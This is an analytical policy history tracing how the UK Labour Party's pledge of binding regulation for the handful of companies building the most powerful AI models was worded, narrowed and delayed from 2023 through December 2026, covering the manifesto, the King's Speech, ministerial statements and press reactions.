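The nearest substitute for the strategy was the package Kyle presented at London Tech Week on 12 June. City AM's *What's in Labour's tech manifesto?* lists easier planning rules for data centres, help with public procurement, tougher AI regulation and a national data library. These were promises in a speech, and nobody presented them as the document Kyle had described to techUK, though they could be seen as the strategy under another name because some of them concern the uptake of AI.

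In July 2024, after the election, Kyle commissioned Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had advised Sunak on AI, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government published it on 13 January 2025 (UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025)). Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, joined Kyle's department for 11 months from November 2024 and says he advised on delivering the plan, according to openDemocracy. The outside influence that can be documented is therefore on the policy for adopting AI after Labour had won, not on the frontier duties.

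It is unclear why Labour dropped the strategy. The election came earlier than many people expected and would have pre-empted any launch planned for late May. A party well ahead in the polls also has little to gain from a detailed document that opponents can attack. Civil servants may also have already taken on some of the detailed work on frontier AI, since Transformer cited a Politico report that officials in the technology department had begun drafting legislation for Labour before the election.

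Labour's missing AI strategy might have had only a page or two on the companies that build the most powerful models, since Kyle described it as a strategy about using AI. But even that could have named the overseer or specified a penalty in Labour's own words. Without it, anyone who wanted more than the manifesto's brief pledge had to piece the policy together from press reports of a November announcement, a television interview and a conference speech.

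Those reports left open whether the law would be strict or mild, and when Kyle favoured a mild law in December 2024, he did not contradict any published Labour text.

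## The manifesto pledge of June 2024

Labour published its manifesto, *Change*, on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the election. Its pledge on frontier AI takes up half a sentence in the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*. To make AI models safe to develop and use, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The rest of the sentence promises to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

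### What Labour kept and what it left out

Most of the pledge's wording dated from November 2023, when Kyle promised binding regulation of "the small group of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Stack reported that Chi Onwurah used nearly the same words at a software conference in February 2024. Both said that Labour would act "urgently". The manifesto changed "small group" to "handful" and dropped "urgently".

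It also leaves out everything more specific that Labour had promised:

- advance reporting of large training runs
- safety testing
- independent oversight of the tests
- information security
- sharing test results with the government

There is no date either, and no penalty or named regulator, though Labour had not announced those before.

Labour had not withdrawn the duties, since "binding regulation" is broad enough to include all of them. Manifestos often leave out detail, but the same chapter divides £7.3 billion among five industries, promises to fix an extra million potholes a year in England, and sets a 2030 target for full gigabit broadband and 5G coverage. Labour evidently gave numbers where it had them, so it had probably not settled the details for frontier AI. The vague pledge also left ministers free to choose a milder law.

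### Kyle's speech the day before

Kyle was a little more specific at London Tech Week on 12 June. According to Davies, he said Labour would keep the AI Safety Institute but "put it on a statutory footing", and a law would make frontier labs "release their safety data". *UK Labour government would legislate for AI rules, lawmaker says* (Krupa, 2024) also reported the promises to keep the Institute and to legislate. Computer Weekly, also reporting before the election, wrote that frontier companies would produce "safety reports", which sounds like less than handing over data.

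Most of the speech was about growth. Kyle said his department would try to get businesses to adopt AI, and cited an official scenario in which widespread adoption was worth £75 billion by the fifth year. Davies noticed that Kyle put few figures on Labour's own plans.

The speech is good evidence of what Kyle intended, but the manifesto does not mention any plans for the Institute. The phrase "on a statutory footing" appears in its economy chapter, but there it describes a new Industrial Strategy Council.

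### Two proposals called "statutory footing"

Kyle applied the phrase to the Institute. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a law firm's briefing, applied it to technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. The difference matters when a company refuses to share its test results or a minister wants to close the Institute.

| What Parliament puts into law | A company refuses to share its results | A minister wants to close the Institute |
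|---|---|---|
| Neither (the position in June 2024) | No legal consequence | The minister can do it without Parliament |
| Companies' testing duties only | The company breaks the law | The minister can do it without Parliament, but someone else must then read the results |
| The Institute only | No legal consequence, unless the Act also lets the Institute demand them | The minister normally needs Parliament to change the law |
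| Both | The company breaks the law | The minister normally needs Parliament to change the law |

An Act covering only the Institute would have been easier to pass, since it need not have cost the companies anything. But it would have protected the Institute less than it seems to, because the government would still have set the budget, and a minister who had lost interest could have cut the Institute's funding instead of closing it.

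It is also unclear which voluntary promises Kyle wanted to put into law. By June 2024 there were two sets, one made at Bletchley on government testing and one made at Seoul on companies' own safety frameworks. In February 2025 ministers told MPs in a written answer that the legislation would build on the Seoul promises and strengthen the Institute's role. This suggests a law mainly about companies' own rules, although Kyle's phrase "release their safety data" sounds closer to a reporting duty.

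In government, Labour put both proposals into one planned bill. According to Tech Monitor, Kyle said in November 2024 that the bill would make the Institute an arm's-length body. The government had already promised the Institute "a permanent remit", in a written answer to Parliament, as part of the same legislation that would place requirements on developers. Ministers presented both proposals as keeping a manifesto commitment, but only the rules for companies had been in the manifesto.

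### What the words allow

"Binding regulation" means rules that companies must obey by law. Parliament could set these rules in an Act or give ministers or a regulator the power to make them. The phrase excludes another voluntary code but leaves open how strict the rules would be. It would cover a law that only required companies to announce their release dates, as well as the licensing system that Lucy Powell wanted in 2023.

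Labour proposed to regulate companies, which has the advantage over regulating products that it covers models customers never see. A company that keeps its best model for its own engineers is still "developing" it. The regulation would not apply to a hospital or bank that only uses a powerful model, but Labour also said it wanted to make the use of AI safe. The neatest reading is that the regulation deals with development and the deepfake ban deals with use, though the drafters may not have thought about it that carefully.

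"Most powerful" is more of a problem because it is a ranking, whereas the capability threshold Labour had proposed in November is a fixed level. If Parliament had defined the most powerful models as the five best in the world, the law would never apply to more than five companies. But the sixth-best model of 2026 may be much better at hacking than the best model of 2024, and its developer would have no duties. A threshold fixed at the level of the best models of 2024 would cover that developer, but by 2026 it would probably cover many others as well.

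A law that covers every model above a certain level of danger is unlikely to affect only a handful of companies for long. Labour wanted to regulate because of the danger, which favours a fixed threshold, but it also promised business that only a few companies would be affected. Ministers could raise the threshold from time to time to keep the number small, but they would then be exempting models they had previously thought dangerous enough to regulate.

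### Which companies are in the handful

The law firm Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that Labour had not confirmed which "handful" of companies it meant. Ten companies had taken part in the Bletchley agreement and sixteen in the Seoul commitments, though sixteen is more than "handful" suggests.

On almost any reading in June 2024, the pledge would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Amazon are less clear cases, since both sold access to other companies' models while building their own. xAI had just raised $6 billion, largely to build computing capacity. It had not yet released a leading model, but "developing" would cover a company that was trying to train one.

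Google DeepMind could be harder for Britain to regulate than its London headquarters suggest, because it belongs to the same American group as Google, which sells products built on its models. If the duty applied only to the London company, the group could make a different subsidiary responsible for training. A careful law would therefore apply to the whole group.

Mistral, a French company, was less than a year old when it claimed in February 2024 that its newest model ranked second in the world, after OpenAI's GPT-4, among models available to businesses through an API. A minister who believed that claim would have counted Mistral among the manifesto's handful of companies, but one who judged companies by their money or computing power probably would not have. By November 2026 the case for including Mistral was weaker. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that companies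 headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models.

In 2024 Chinese models were generally behind American ones, so it would have been easy to leave Chinese developers out. Two years later the committee expected cheap Chinese open-weight models to spread quickly and become widely embedded in the economy. If a Beijing company has no British office and publishes its weights, Parliament can order it to report its test results but can't do much if it refuses. The government would find it easier to enforce rules against British businesses that host or use the model, but the pledge covers only developers.

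Labour did not propose a threshold for when modifying someone else's model counts as developing one of the most powerful models. A British firm with thirty staff might adapt an open-weight model to answer tenants' questions about repairs. It should be outside the law, because thousands of businesses do something similar. But another firm might spend almost as much on further training of the same model as the original developer did, until it was better at finding security holes than anything else available. That firm would be developing one of the most powerful models. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power.

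"Handful" is not a legal definition, so ministers would have needed a test for which companies the law covered. Parliament had passed one possible model in May 2024, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which lets the competition regulator designate powerful technology companies one at a time and set special rules for each. But a company qualifies only if its turnover is above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, which would have left out OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. An AI law would have needed a test based on capability or computing power instead.

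Ministers kept the narrow scope after the election, at least in their statements. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* summarised their reply to a Commons committee as promising legislation for the "still small number" of organisations at the frontier. The word "still" suggests they expected the number to grow.

The government took a different approach in October 2026, when it added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the clause's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with further regulations to follow. Smith thinks the clause is very broad. If an energy company uses a model, or builds on an open-weight one, she writes, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical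 supplier. Coverage would then depend on who uses the model, and could extend to a large number of developers.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads the clause much more narrowly, as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent. His own company monitors its AI agents, and he wants a stricter law. He reports that when Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. On either reading, the clause does not deliver the rules Labour's manifesto promised on how a few companies develop their models, because it is about attacks and failures affecting important services.

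### The pledge's neighbours in the manifesto

The manifesto made the deepfake and frontier pledges in the same sentence, but they were very different. The deepfake ban covered a specific act, and the idea was not controversial. The Conservative government had announced a similar offence in April 2024, but its bill fell when Sunak called the election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, passed about a year after the manifesto, made it an offence to create intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. The frontier pledge had no draft text to start from and required decisions about thresholds, tests and regulators.

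The two sentences before the pledge cover the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Kyle had announced in March. It would bring together existing government functions and help regulators update their rules. UKTN had reported that the office would also set targets for approval times and compare them with those of other countries, so the aim was mostly to get new products to market faster.

Under the manifesto, the office would help regulators work faster but would have no power over AI companies itself. Mishcon de Reya nonetheless took it to be the means of introducing the binding rules, and LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) contrasted it with the Conservatives' decision not to create a central AI regulator. Osborne Clarke thought it unclear whether the office would oversee AI regulation at all. The government opened it in October 2024.

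Labour also promised an industrial strategy to support the AI sector, fewer planning barriers to data centres, and a National Data Library. A government can help companies build data centres and still require them to report their test results, but these promises suggest that Labour wanted AI to bring economic growth, as does the pledge's place in the chapter on growth. The manifesto did not give the reasons Kyle had given in November, such as terrorism and threats to elections, beside the pledge.

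### The Conservative and Liberal Democrat manifestos

The Conservatives offered to continue their existing approach. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) described their manifesto as having few new commitments on technology. Their main promise on AI was over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, which, as Davies pointed out, the chancellor had already announced the previous autumn. They did not propose a law for frontier developers. Pinsent Masons (2024) wrote that the existing voluntary commitments provided for the Institute to test frontier models before public use. That description is generous, because the Institute reportedly had little access that spring.

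The Liberal Democrats proposed a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, with particular attention to transparency, bias and privacy. They also wanted to work with other countries on common standards for testing, monitoring and auditing AI. Their plan would have affected far more organisations than Labour's, including public bodies that use AI to make decisions about people. Unlike Labour's pledge, it also mentioned testing.

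Labour's manifesto was the only one of the three to promise binding rules specifically for the companies building the most powerful models. The Liberal Democrat manifesto offered more to voters worried about biased recruitment software.

### How the pledge got into the manifesto

Under Clause V of Labour's rule book, a meeting of the party's ruling National Executive Committee, senior frontbenchers, trade union representatives and others decides on the manifesto. In practice the leader's team writes the draft, and those attending argue about particular lines. The 2024 meeting took place on 7 June. The public dispute was over workers' rights and jobs in North Sea oil and gas. The union Unite thought the manifesto was too weak on both and declined to endorse it. AI does not seem to have been an issue.

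In its 2023 programme, Labour had promised only to "explore whether" to regulate the companies that make foundation models. In the June 2024 manifesto it pledged to regulate them, but gave less detail about how than Kyle had in his speeches.

Kyle spoke at London Tech Week five days after the meeting, when the party had already agreed the manifesto text. His promises about safety data and the Institute went beyond the manifesto, which was published the next day.

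### The Salisbury convention

The convention that the Lords do not block manifesto bills dates from 1945, when Labour won a large majority in the Commons but had only 16 peers in a House full of Conservatives. Viscount Cranborne, the Conservative leader in the Lords and later Marquess of Salisbury, accepted that peers should not block measures that the government had put to the voters. A committee of both Houses restated the convention in 2006. Under it, the Lords:

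- give a manifesto bill a second reading, which is the vote on its general principle
- do not pass wrecking amendments that change the manifesto's intention
- send the bill back to the Commons in reasonable time

The convention is not law, and courts do not enforce it. Its main benefit to a government is saving time. If peers ignored it, the Commons could still use the Parliament Acts to pass most bills without their consent, but that takes about a year.

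A bill requiring a few frontier developers to share test results would clearly qualify, but one requiring every employer to register its recruitment software would not, because Labour had not promised that. A bill that only established the Institute in law probably would not qualify either, because that promise came from Kyle's speech, not the manifesto.

Because the pledge is vague, the convention would protect the existence of a frontier AI law better than its contents. Suppose the government's bill required companies to give officials all their test results, and peers amended it so that companies only had to publish a summary. Ministers could say that this wrecked the bill, but peers could reply that a duty to publish is still binding regulation, and nothing in the manifesto would prove them wrong. If Labour had included advance reporting and test results in the manifesto, peers would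 have found it much harder to remove them.

All of this depends on ministers introducing a bill. The convention restrains peers but does not oblige a government to keep its promises. By September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the expected AI bill had still not appeared, even after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister.

The Lords were not the obstacle. Mondaq reports that peers were frustrated by the lack of legislation, and Miller credits the Lords with adding AI agents to the cyber bill, though ministers had proposed the clause. The manifesto's protection would be useful if a future bill met organised opposition from peers who thought it would drive companies away, but there was little sign of such opposition by late 2026. The protection also lasts only until the next general election, due by August 2029, when the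 winning party will have a new manifesto.

By then, people had begun to remember the pledge as larger than it was. Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an article in a Labour-left magazine, urges Burnham to return to the "comprehensive AI Bill" that the manifesto promised, and quotes the sentence about a handful of companies. The manifesto did not mention a bill, and a law for a handful of companies would not be comprehensive. The mistake is understandable, because ministers talked about an AI bill for much of the time after the election, but the manifesto committed Labour only to the narrower law.

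In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans put no new obligation on developers, and that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), names only one bill that the government will pass, the one on cyber security.

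## The King's Speech of July 2024

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024 and had thirteen days to prepare its first King's Speech. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the companies building the most powerful AI models but had not described the rules, so ministers had no published policy for lawyers to draft a bill from. On 17 July the King announced that the government intended to legislate, but he did not name a bill.

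### What the press expected

The day after the election, Transformer relayed a Politico report that an AI bill was unlikely to be in the new government's first King's Speech. Politico had also reported that officials were already drafting legislation. The two reports are compatible, because a department can work on a bill for a year or more before a minister is ready to introduce it.

On the eve of the speech, the Financial Times reported that Starmer would announce an AI bill in it, according to UKTN's *AI bill expected in Starmer's first King's Speech in shift from Sunak* (2024). The bill would reportedly focus on the production of large language models and improve the legal safeguards around advanced AI. The Cabinet Office declined to comment. Muffett, in *Starmer plans to introduce AI bill in King's Speech*, quoted a Financial Times passage that recalled Kyle's hope of a "statutory code"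 on test data, so readers could easily assume that the bill would contain one.

Some predictions went well beyond anything Labour had proposed. Euronews (2024) wrote that many people had expected a law similar to the EU's AI Act, which covers uses of AI across the economy as well as the most powerful models. It also said the Conservative government had announced the missing bill, although Sunak had ruled out legislation in the short term.

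After the speech, Politico reported that ministers had dropped a standalone bill at the last minute, according to *Data Policy Digest* (2024), a newsletter from Connected by Data, a group that campaigns on how organisations use data. If that is right, Politico's early doubts and the Financial Times's later prediction may both have been accurate when they appeared. Alternatively, someone briefing the press may have mistaken a promise to legislate for a promise of a bill.

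The best evidence for a late change is a video released by Kyle's department, in which he outlined three bills, including one to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. The official list had only two bills from his department, on data and cyber security. He may have recorded the video while the third was still on the list, or he may have been describing a bill he expected to introduce later in the session.

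### Reading the sentence

The King said the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on those ..." (official text: 10 Downing Street, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024).

The sentence on AI is the only one in the speech in which the government would "seek" to have legislation. For other laws the wording is "a Bill will be introduced" or "will legislate". Ministers mostly used "seek" for things a government cannot deliver by itself, such as reducing NHS waiting times and resetting relations with European partners, but a government with a landslide majority can usually pass a law whenever it likes.

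"Establish" is an odd verb to use about a law. Ministers introduce bills and Parliament passes them, while governments establish organisations, such as the Industrial Strategy Council a few lines earlier in the speech. But "establish" can also mean "find out", in which case ministers were promising to work out what kind of law would be suitable. Coulter's Reuters article, *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, took it in roughly this way, reporting that the government would "explore how to effectively regulate" them.

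"The appropriate legislation" could mean an Act on AI, a few clauses in a bill about something else, or regulations under an existing Act. Ministers would also decide what was appropriate, so they could choose a very short law and still claim to have kept the promise.

The next phrase, "place requirements on", is firmer. Requirements in an Act of Parliament are binding, so the phrase preserves the main point of the manifesto pledge, going beyond voluntary promises. But neither the sentence nor the manifesto specifies what the companies would have to do.

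The King's Speech phrase "those working to develop" is broader in one respect than the manifesto, which promised to regulate a "handful of companies". The new wording drops both "handful" and "companies", so it would cover a university or public laboratory that trained a leading model, though hardly any could have afforded to in 2024. Read literally, it fits individual engineers better than the companies that employ them, but nobody seems to have thought that ministers meant to regulate individual staff.

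"Working to" also makes it clearer that the law could apply before a model exists. A requirement to report training in advance would have to apply at that stage, because a company about to start training has only a plan. The manifesto had promised safe "development and use", but the King mentioned only development, which removed the ambiguity about organisations that only use a model.

The position of the sentence on AI confused some readers. It comes directly after the Employment Rights Bill, in the same paragraph, and begins with "It", meaning the government. PPA, a publishers' trade body, took the requirements on AI developers to be part of the employment bill. Connected by Data read it the same way at first but had dropped that reading by the end of the week. In the published text, the bill's title appears in brackets before the sentence on AI, which suggests that the two are separate.

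### The bills around it and the briefing notes

Downing Street's text gives 29 bill titles in brackets beside the measures they refer to, including the Better Buses Bill and the Football Governance Bill. A few other measures have no title, such as a promise to restrict the advertising of junk food to children. The absence of a title for an AI bill therefore strongly suggested, but did not prove, that there was no such bill.

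The government publishes briefing notes with every King's Speech to explain what each bill is for and what it will contain. The 2024 notes run to 104 pages, and DAC Beachcroft's *The King's Speech*, a law firm's analysis, found "artificial intelligence" in them only twice, neither time in a way that pointed to an AI bill. Osborne Clarke's *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* identifies the two places as the King's own sentence on AI and Starmer's introduction, in which he promised to harness the power of AI "as we look to strengthen safety frameworks".

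Connected by Data counted a third reference to AI, in the entry for the Product Safety and Metrology Bill. The bill would let the government update product rules to keep pace with technology "such as AI". DAC Beachcroft probably missed the reference because the entry uses the abbreviation. The bill covered products on sale, so it might have helped with an unsafe AI toy but would have done little about a model still in a laboratory.

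Taylor Wessing's *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) pointed out that, oddly, the speech mentioned AI legislation but the briefing notes' list of bills did not, while the reverse was true of the data and cyber security bills. Clifford Chance's *Labour's approach to UK digital regulation* (2024) told clients that the notes proposed no immediate law on AI development but did propose reviving parts of the Conservatives' data bill.

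The notes were a better guide to later legislation than the speech itself. The King mentioned neither the data bill, which Parliament passed in 2025, nor the cyber security bill, which ministers used in October 2026 for the clause on AI incidents.

### What a sentence without a bill commits a government to

Neither a sentence in the King's Speech nor a named bill legally commits a government to anything, and ministers can delay or drop a named bill. In practice, though, the two differ. A committee of ministers decides which bills will get time in Parliament and a share of the government's specialist drafters. Unlike a sentence on its own, a bill on the committee's list has a team, a rough timetable and a minister who will look bad if it fails to appear.

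Ministers can also promise a draft bill, as they did for leasehold reform and for a ban on conversion practices. They publish the full text for criticism and leave Parliament to pass a final version later, perhaps in another session. A draft would have suited frontier AI, since Labour wanted to act but had not settled the details. In the speech's sentence on AI, however, the government did not promise even a draft bill.

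The King's Speech was still of some use to those who wanted a law, because peers and MPs could quote it at ministers. On 30 July, Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, asked in the House of Lords what the government's plans were. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replied that "as set out in the King's Speech, we will establish legislation" with targeted requirements on a handful of companies, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament. She left out the words "seek to", which made her promise firmer than the one in the speech.

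Ministers could still introduce a bill later, even though the speech did not include one. Near its end, the speech has the usual line "Other measures will be laid before you", which lets a government bring in measures it did not announce. For example, Maeve Walsh of the Online Safety Act Network pointed out that week that no bill had been identified for the manifesto's ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, but ministers later added it to the data bill.

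The speech set no deadline for AI legislation. The natural deadline was the end of the session, which came in spring 2026, but the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) understood the government to have promised legislation "in this Parliament", which could last until 2029.

### What Sunak and Starmer told MPs

The Commons debated the speech that afternoon. In *2024 Speech on the Loyal Address*, Sunak (2024), now Leader of the Opposition, criticised the government's desire to impose "new, potentially rigid legislation on technologies such as artificial intelligence". He said that Britain had the world's third-largest technology sector and led on AI safety, and he warned MPs not to endanger that position.

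Sunak had to say "potentially" because there was no text he could call rigid. His reference to "technologies such as" AI also made the plan sound as if it covered more than a few developers. He had conceded at Bletchley that binding rules would probably be needed one day, so he and Starmer still disagreed mainly about timing, and Starmer had just put off the decision.

Hansard (2024) records Starmer promising to "harness the power of artificial intelligence" in a list of measures for economic growth, between cheaper British energy and better public transport. In the briefing notes he had followed the same words with a reference to safety frameworks, which he left out of the list.

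Andrew Griffith, the new shadow technology secretary, accused Labour of an instinct to "regulate first, ask questions later", which he thought would put Britain's AI sector and countless jobs at risk. The timing of his complaint was odd, because the government had just declined to announce any regulation.

### Reactions outside Parliament

Nathan Benaich, founding partner of the AI investment firm Air Street Capital, told Coulter that AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief" that the government had not rushed into regulating frontier models. He called Britain's cautious, sector-based approach a crucial advantage over the EU and wanted ministers to be extremely careful about changing it. Labour had not proposed to replace that approach for most of the economy, though.

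Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, welcomed the government's intention to carry out the manifesto commitment but said it needed to "maintain momentum" and introduce a bill as soon as practicable. She argued that AI systems were already part of people's daily lives and public services. This is a good reason to regulate AI, but it only partly supports the law Labour had in mind, which would have dealt with how companies develop a few very powerful models.

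The bill's absence also disappointed publishers, who were concerned about copyright. Buttle (2024), in *Disappointment for publishers as Artificial Intelligence Bill missing from King's Speech*, wrote in the trade publication Press Gazette that Labour had "softened" its commitment and that a quick answer to the dispute over AI and copyright was now less likely. Labour's frontier proposals had not covered copyright since Kyle took over the subject from Powell, so the bill would probably not have covered it either. But peers and MPs could have tried to add it by amendment, as peers did with the data bill in 2025, when they held that bill up for weeks in an attempt to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used.

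The lawyers' notes were more neutral. Slaughter and May's *Is the UK getting an AI bill?* observed that the previous government had already suggested requirements for the most powerful models. The sentence was close to what Conservative ministers had written in February 2024, when they accepted that binding rules would come eventually. UKTN (2024), however, called the announcement the first concrete step towards a new regulatory regime, but accepted that it did not explicitly commit the government to a bill.

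### Why there was no bill

Downing Street's explanation, reported by Politico and relayed by Connected by Data, was that the government was committed to legislating but wanted to get it right. This had some merit, since Labour had been in office for less than two weeks and had not yet chosen a threshold, an overseer or a penalty. But governments often say this when they have changed their minds, and both facts were also true a few days earlier, when the press was confidently predicting a bill.

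Another theory is that ministers were worried about growth. An unnamed technology leader quoted in the Financial Times suspected that they "didn't want to upset their growth narrative", and GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* repeated the remark. This is a guess by someone outside the government, though it fits the way Starmer talked about AI that day. But if ministers had only wanted to reassure investors, they could have cut the sentence altogether, and keeping it gave the Conservatives something to attack.

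Nick Reiners, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, suggested to GZERO Media that each department may be able to bring only a limited number of bills in a session, and that AI was a lower priority. Kyle's department got two bills, both easier ones. The data bill, for example, reused large parts of a Conservative bill that had almost become law before the election. Connected by Data counted 40 bills in the whole programme, a lot by recent standards, so ministers were not generally reluctant to legislate. But a long list increases competition for drafters and debating time.

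Mark Ferguson of Pinsent Masons thought the speech was as much about showing voters the government's priorities as about listing laws. If so, the lack of a frontier AI bill is a fair indication that the subject ranked below buses and football, which both had bills.

Horten (2024), in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, published a week after the speech, suggested that lobbying at least partly explained the bill's absence, citing reports that Kyle had met technology companies in June. That meeting came before the Financial Times reported that a bill was on its way, so it cannot by itself explain why ministers removed the bill in mid-July. Companies may well have kept lobbying after the election, but that would need separate evidence.

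None of these explanations comes from a named person who took part in the decision. The most likely is that the bill was not ready and nobody senior thought it urgent enough to announce anyway. Concern about growth may have made it easier to leave the bill out.

### Kyle's statement of 26 July

Nine days after the speech, Kyle gave more detail in a written ministerial statement, which puts a policy on Parliament's record without the minister having to speak or take questions. A minister repeated it in the Lords the same day, as recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Most of the statement concerned Matt Clifford's forthcoming plan for using AI to raise productivity. Kyle cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that Britain could eventually gain up to 1.5% a year. The last few paragraphs covered the regulation of frontier AI.

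Kyle repeated the intention to legislate and described it as a manifesto commitment. He then made four points about the proposed law:

- It would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit.
- It would apply to the small number of developers of the most powerful models, with no new rules for people who use AI.
- It would focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today".
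- The government would "shortly" launch a consultation on it.

The first point restored a promise Kyle had made in June, which both the manifesto and the King's Speech had left out. The second brought back the reference to a small number of companies. Kyle did not mention advance reporting, test results, independent oversight or information security.

He also said that the law would support growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty" for developers. A clear law can do this because companies can plan around rules they have read, but announcing a law without a text or a date increases uncertainty until the text appears.

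The focus on future systems was new in Labour's public statements, though Politico had reported almost the same phrase from a background briefing in the week of the speech. It could mean that the law would exempt any model already on sale when it took effect. For example, if the law began in January 2026 and researchers then found that a model on sale since 2024 gave good help with cyberattacks, the company would have no duty to tell anyone. It would have duties only for its next model. Developers would not have to go back and test old products, but a model does not become safer with age, and people often find new ways to misuse one long after its release.

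On this reading, delay would also narrow the law's coverage, since each year without legislation would exempt another generation of models. Alternatively, Kyle could have meant models more capable than any that existed in July 2024. Delay would then widen the coverage, because developers kept improving their models and almost every leading one would be covered from the first day. Kyle's statement fits either meaning, and which one to adopt would have been a good question for the consultation.

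The consultation did not open in 2024. In December that year ministers launched one on copyright and AI, which was a separate subject.

### How the wording changed

Labour and its ministers had by now described the proposed law in six main ways in under nine months.

| | Announcement, November 2023 | BBC interview, February 2024 | Kyle's speech, 12 June 2024 | Manifesto, 13 June 2024 | King's Speech, 17 July 2024 | Kyle's statement, 26 July 2024 |
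|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it would cover | A small group of companies | Companies doing advanced AI research | Frontier labs | A "handful" of companies | "Those working to develop" the most powerful models | A small number of developers |
| Legal form | "Binding regulation" | "Statutory code" | Legislation | "Binding regulation" | "Appropriate legislation" | Legislation, after a consultation |
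| Report training in advance | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Test models for safety | Yes | Implied | Implied | No | No | No |
| Independent oversight of tests | Yes | Partly, through the Institute | No | No | No | No |
| Information security | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Share test results | No | Yes, with the government | Yes, but "release" is ambiguous | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Institute in law | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

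"No" means only that the wording did not mention the duty. Labour never announced that it had dropped one.

All six versions include the promise of a law, so Labour did not go back to relying on voluntary agreements in anything it published during these months. The detail, however, disappeared. The November announcement contained the most duties but left out the one Kyle promoted hardest in February, and nobody ever listed all the duties in one place.

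Outsiders therefore had to choose their own evidence for what the King's sentence meant. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* connected it with the manifesto and with Kyle's remarks in June about the existing voluntary code, whereas Bird & Bird relied on his February promise on test results. Harbottle & Lewis' clients might have expected the government to make existing promises enforceable, while Bird & Bird's might have expected to disclose much more.

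### The pledge in December 2026

By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to carry out the pledge. The session that began in July 2024 had ended without one. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention one either. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Guardian reported that plans for compulsory testing had lapsed.

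On 30 November Burnham proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The middle two resemble the duties Kyle announced in November 2023, but Burnham did not propose putting them into British law. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. Even if they sign, companies would have no legal duty until a country legislated. Some of the pressure to legislate now comes from the industry. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*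 notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his own principles for AI legislation that month, including testing, auditing and independent evaluators.
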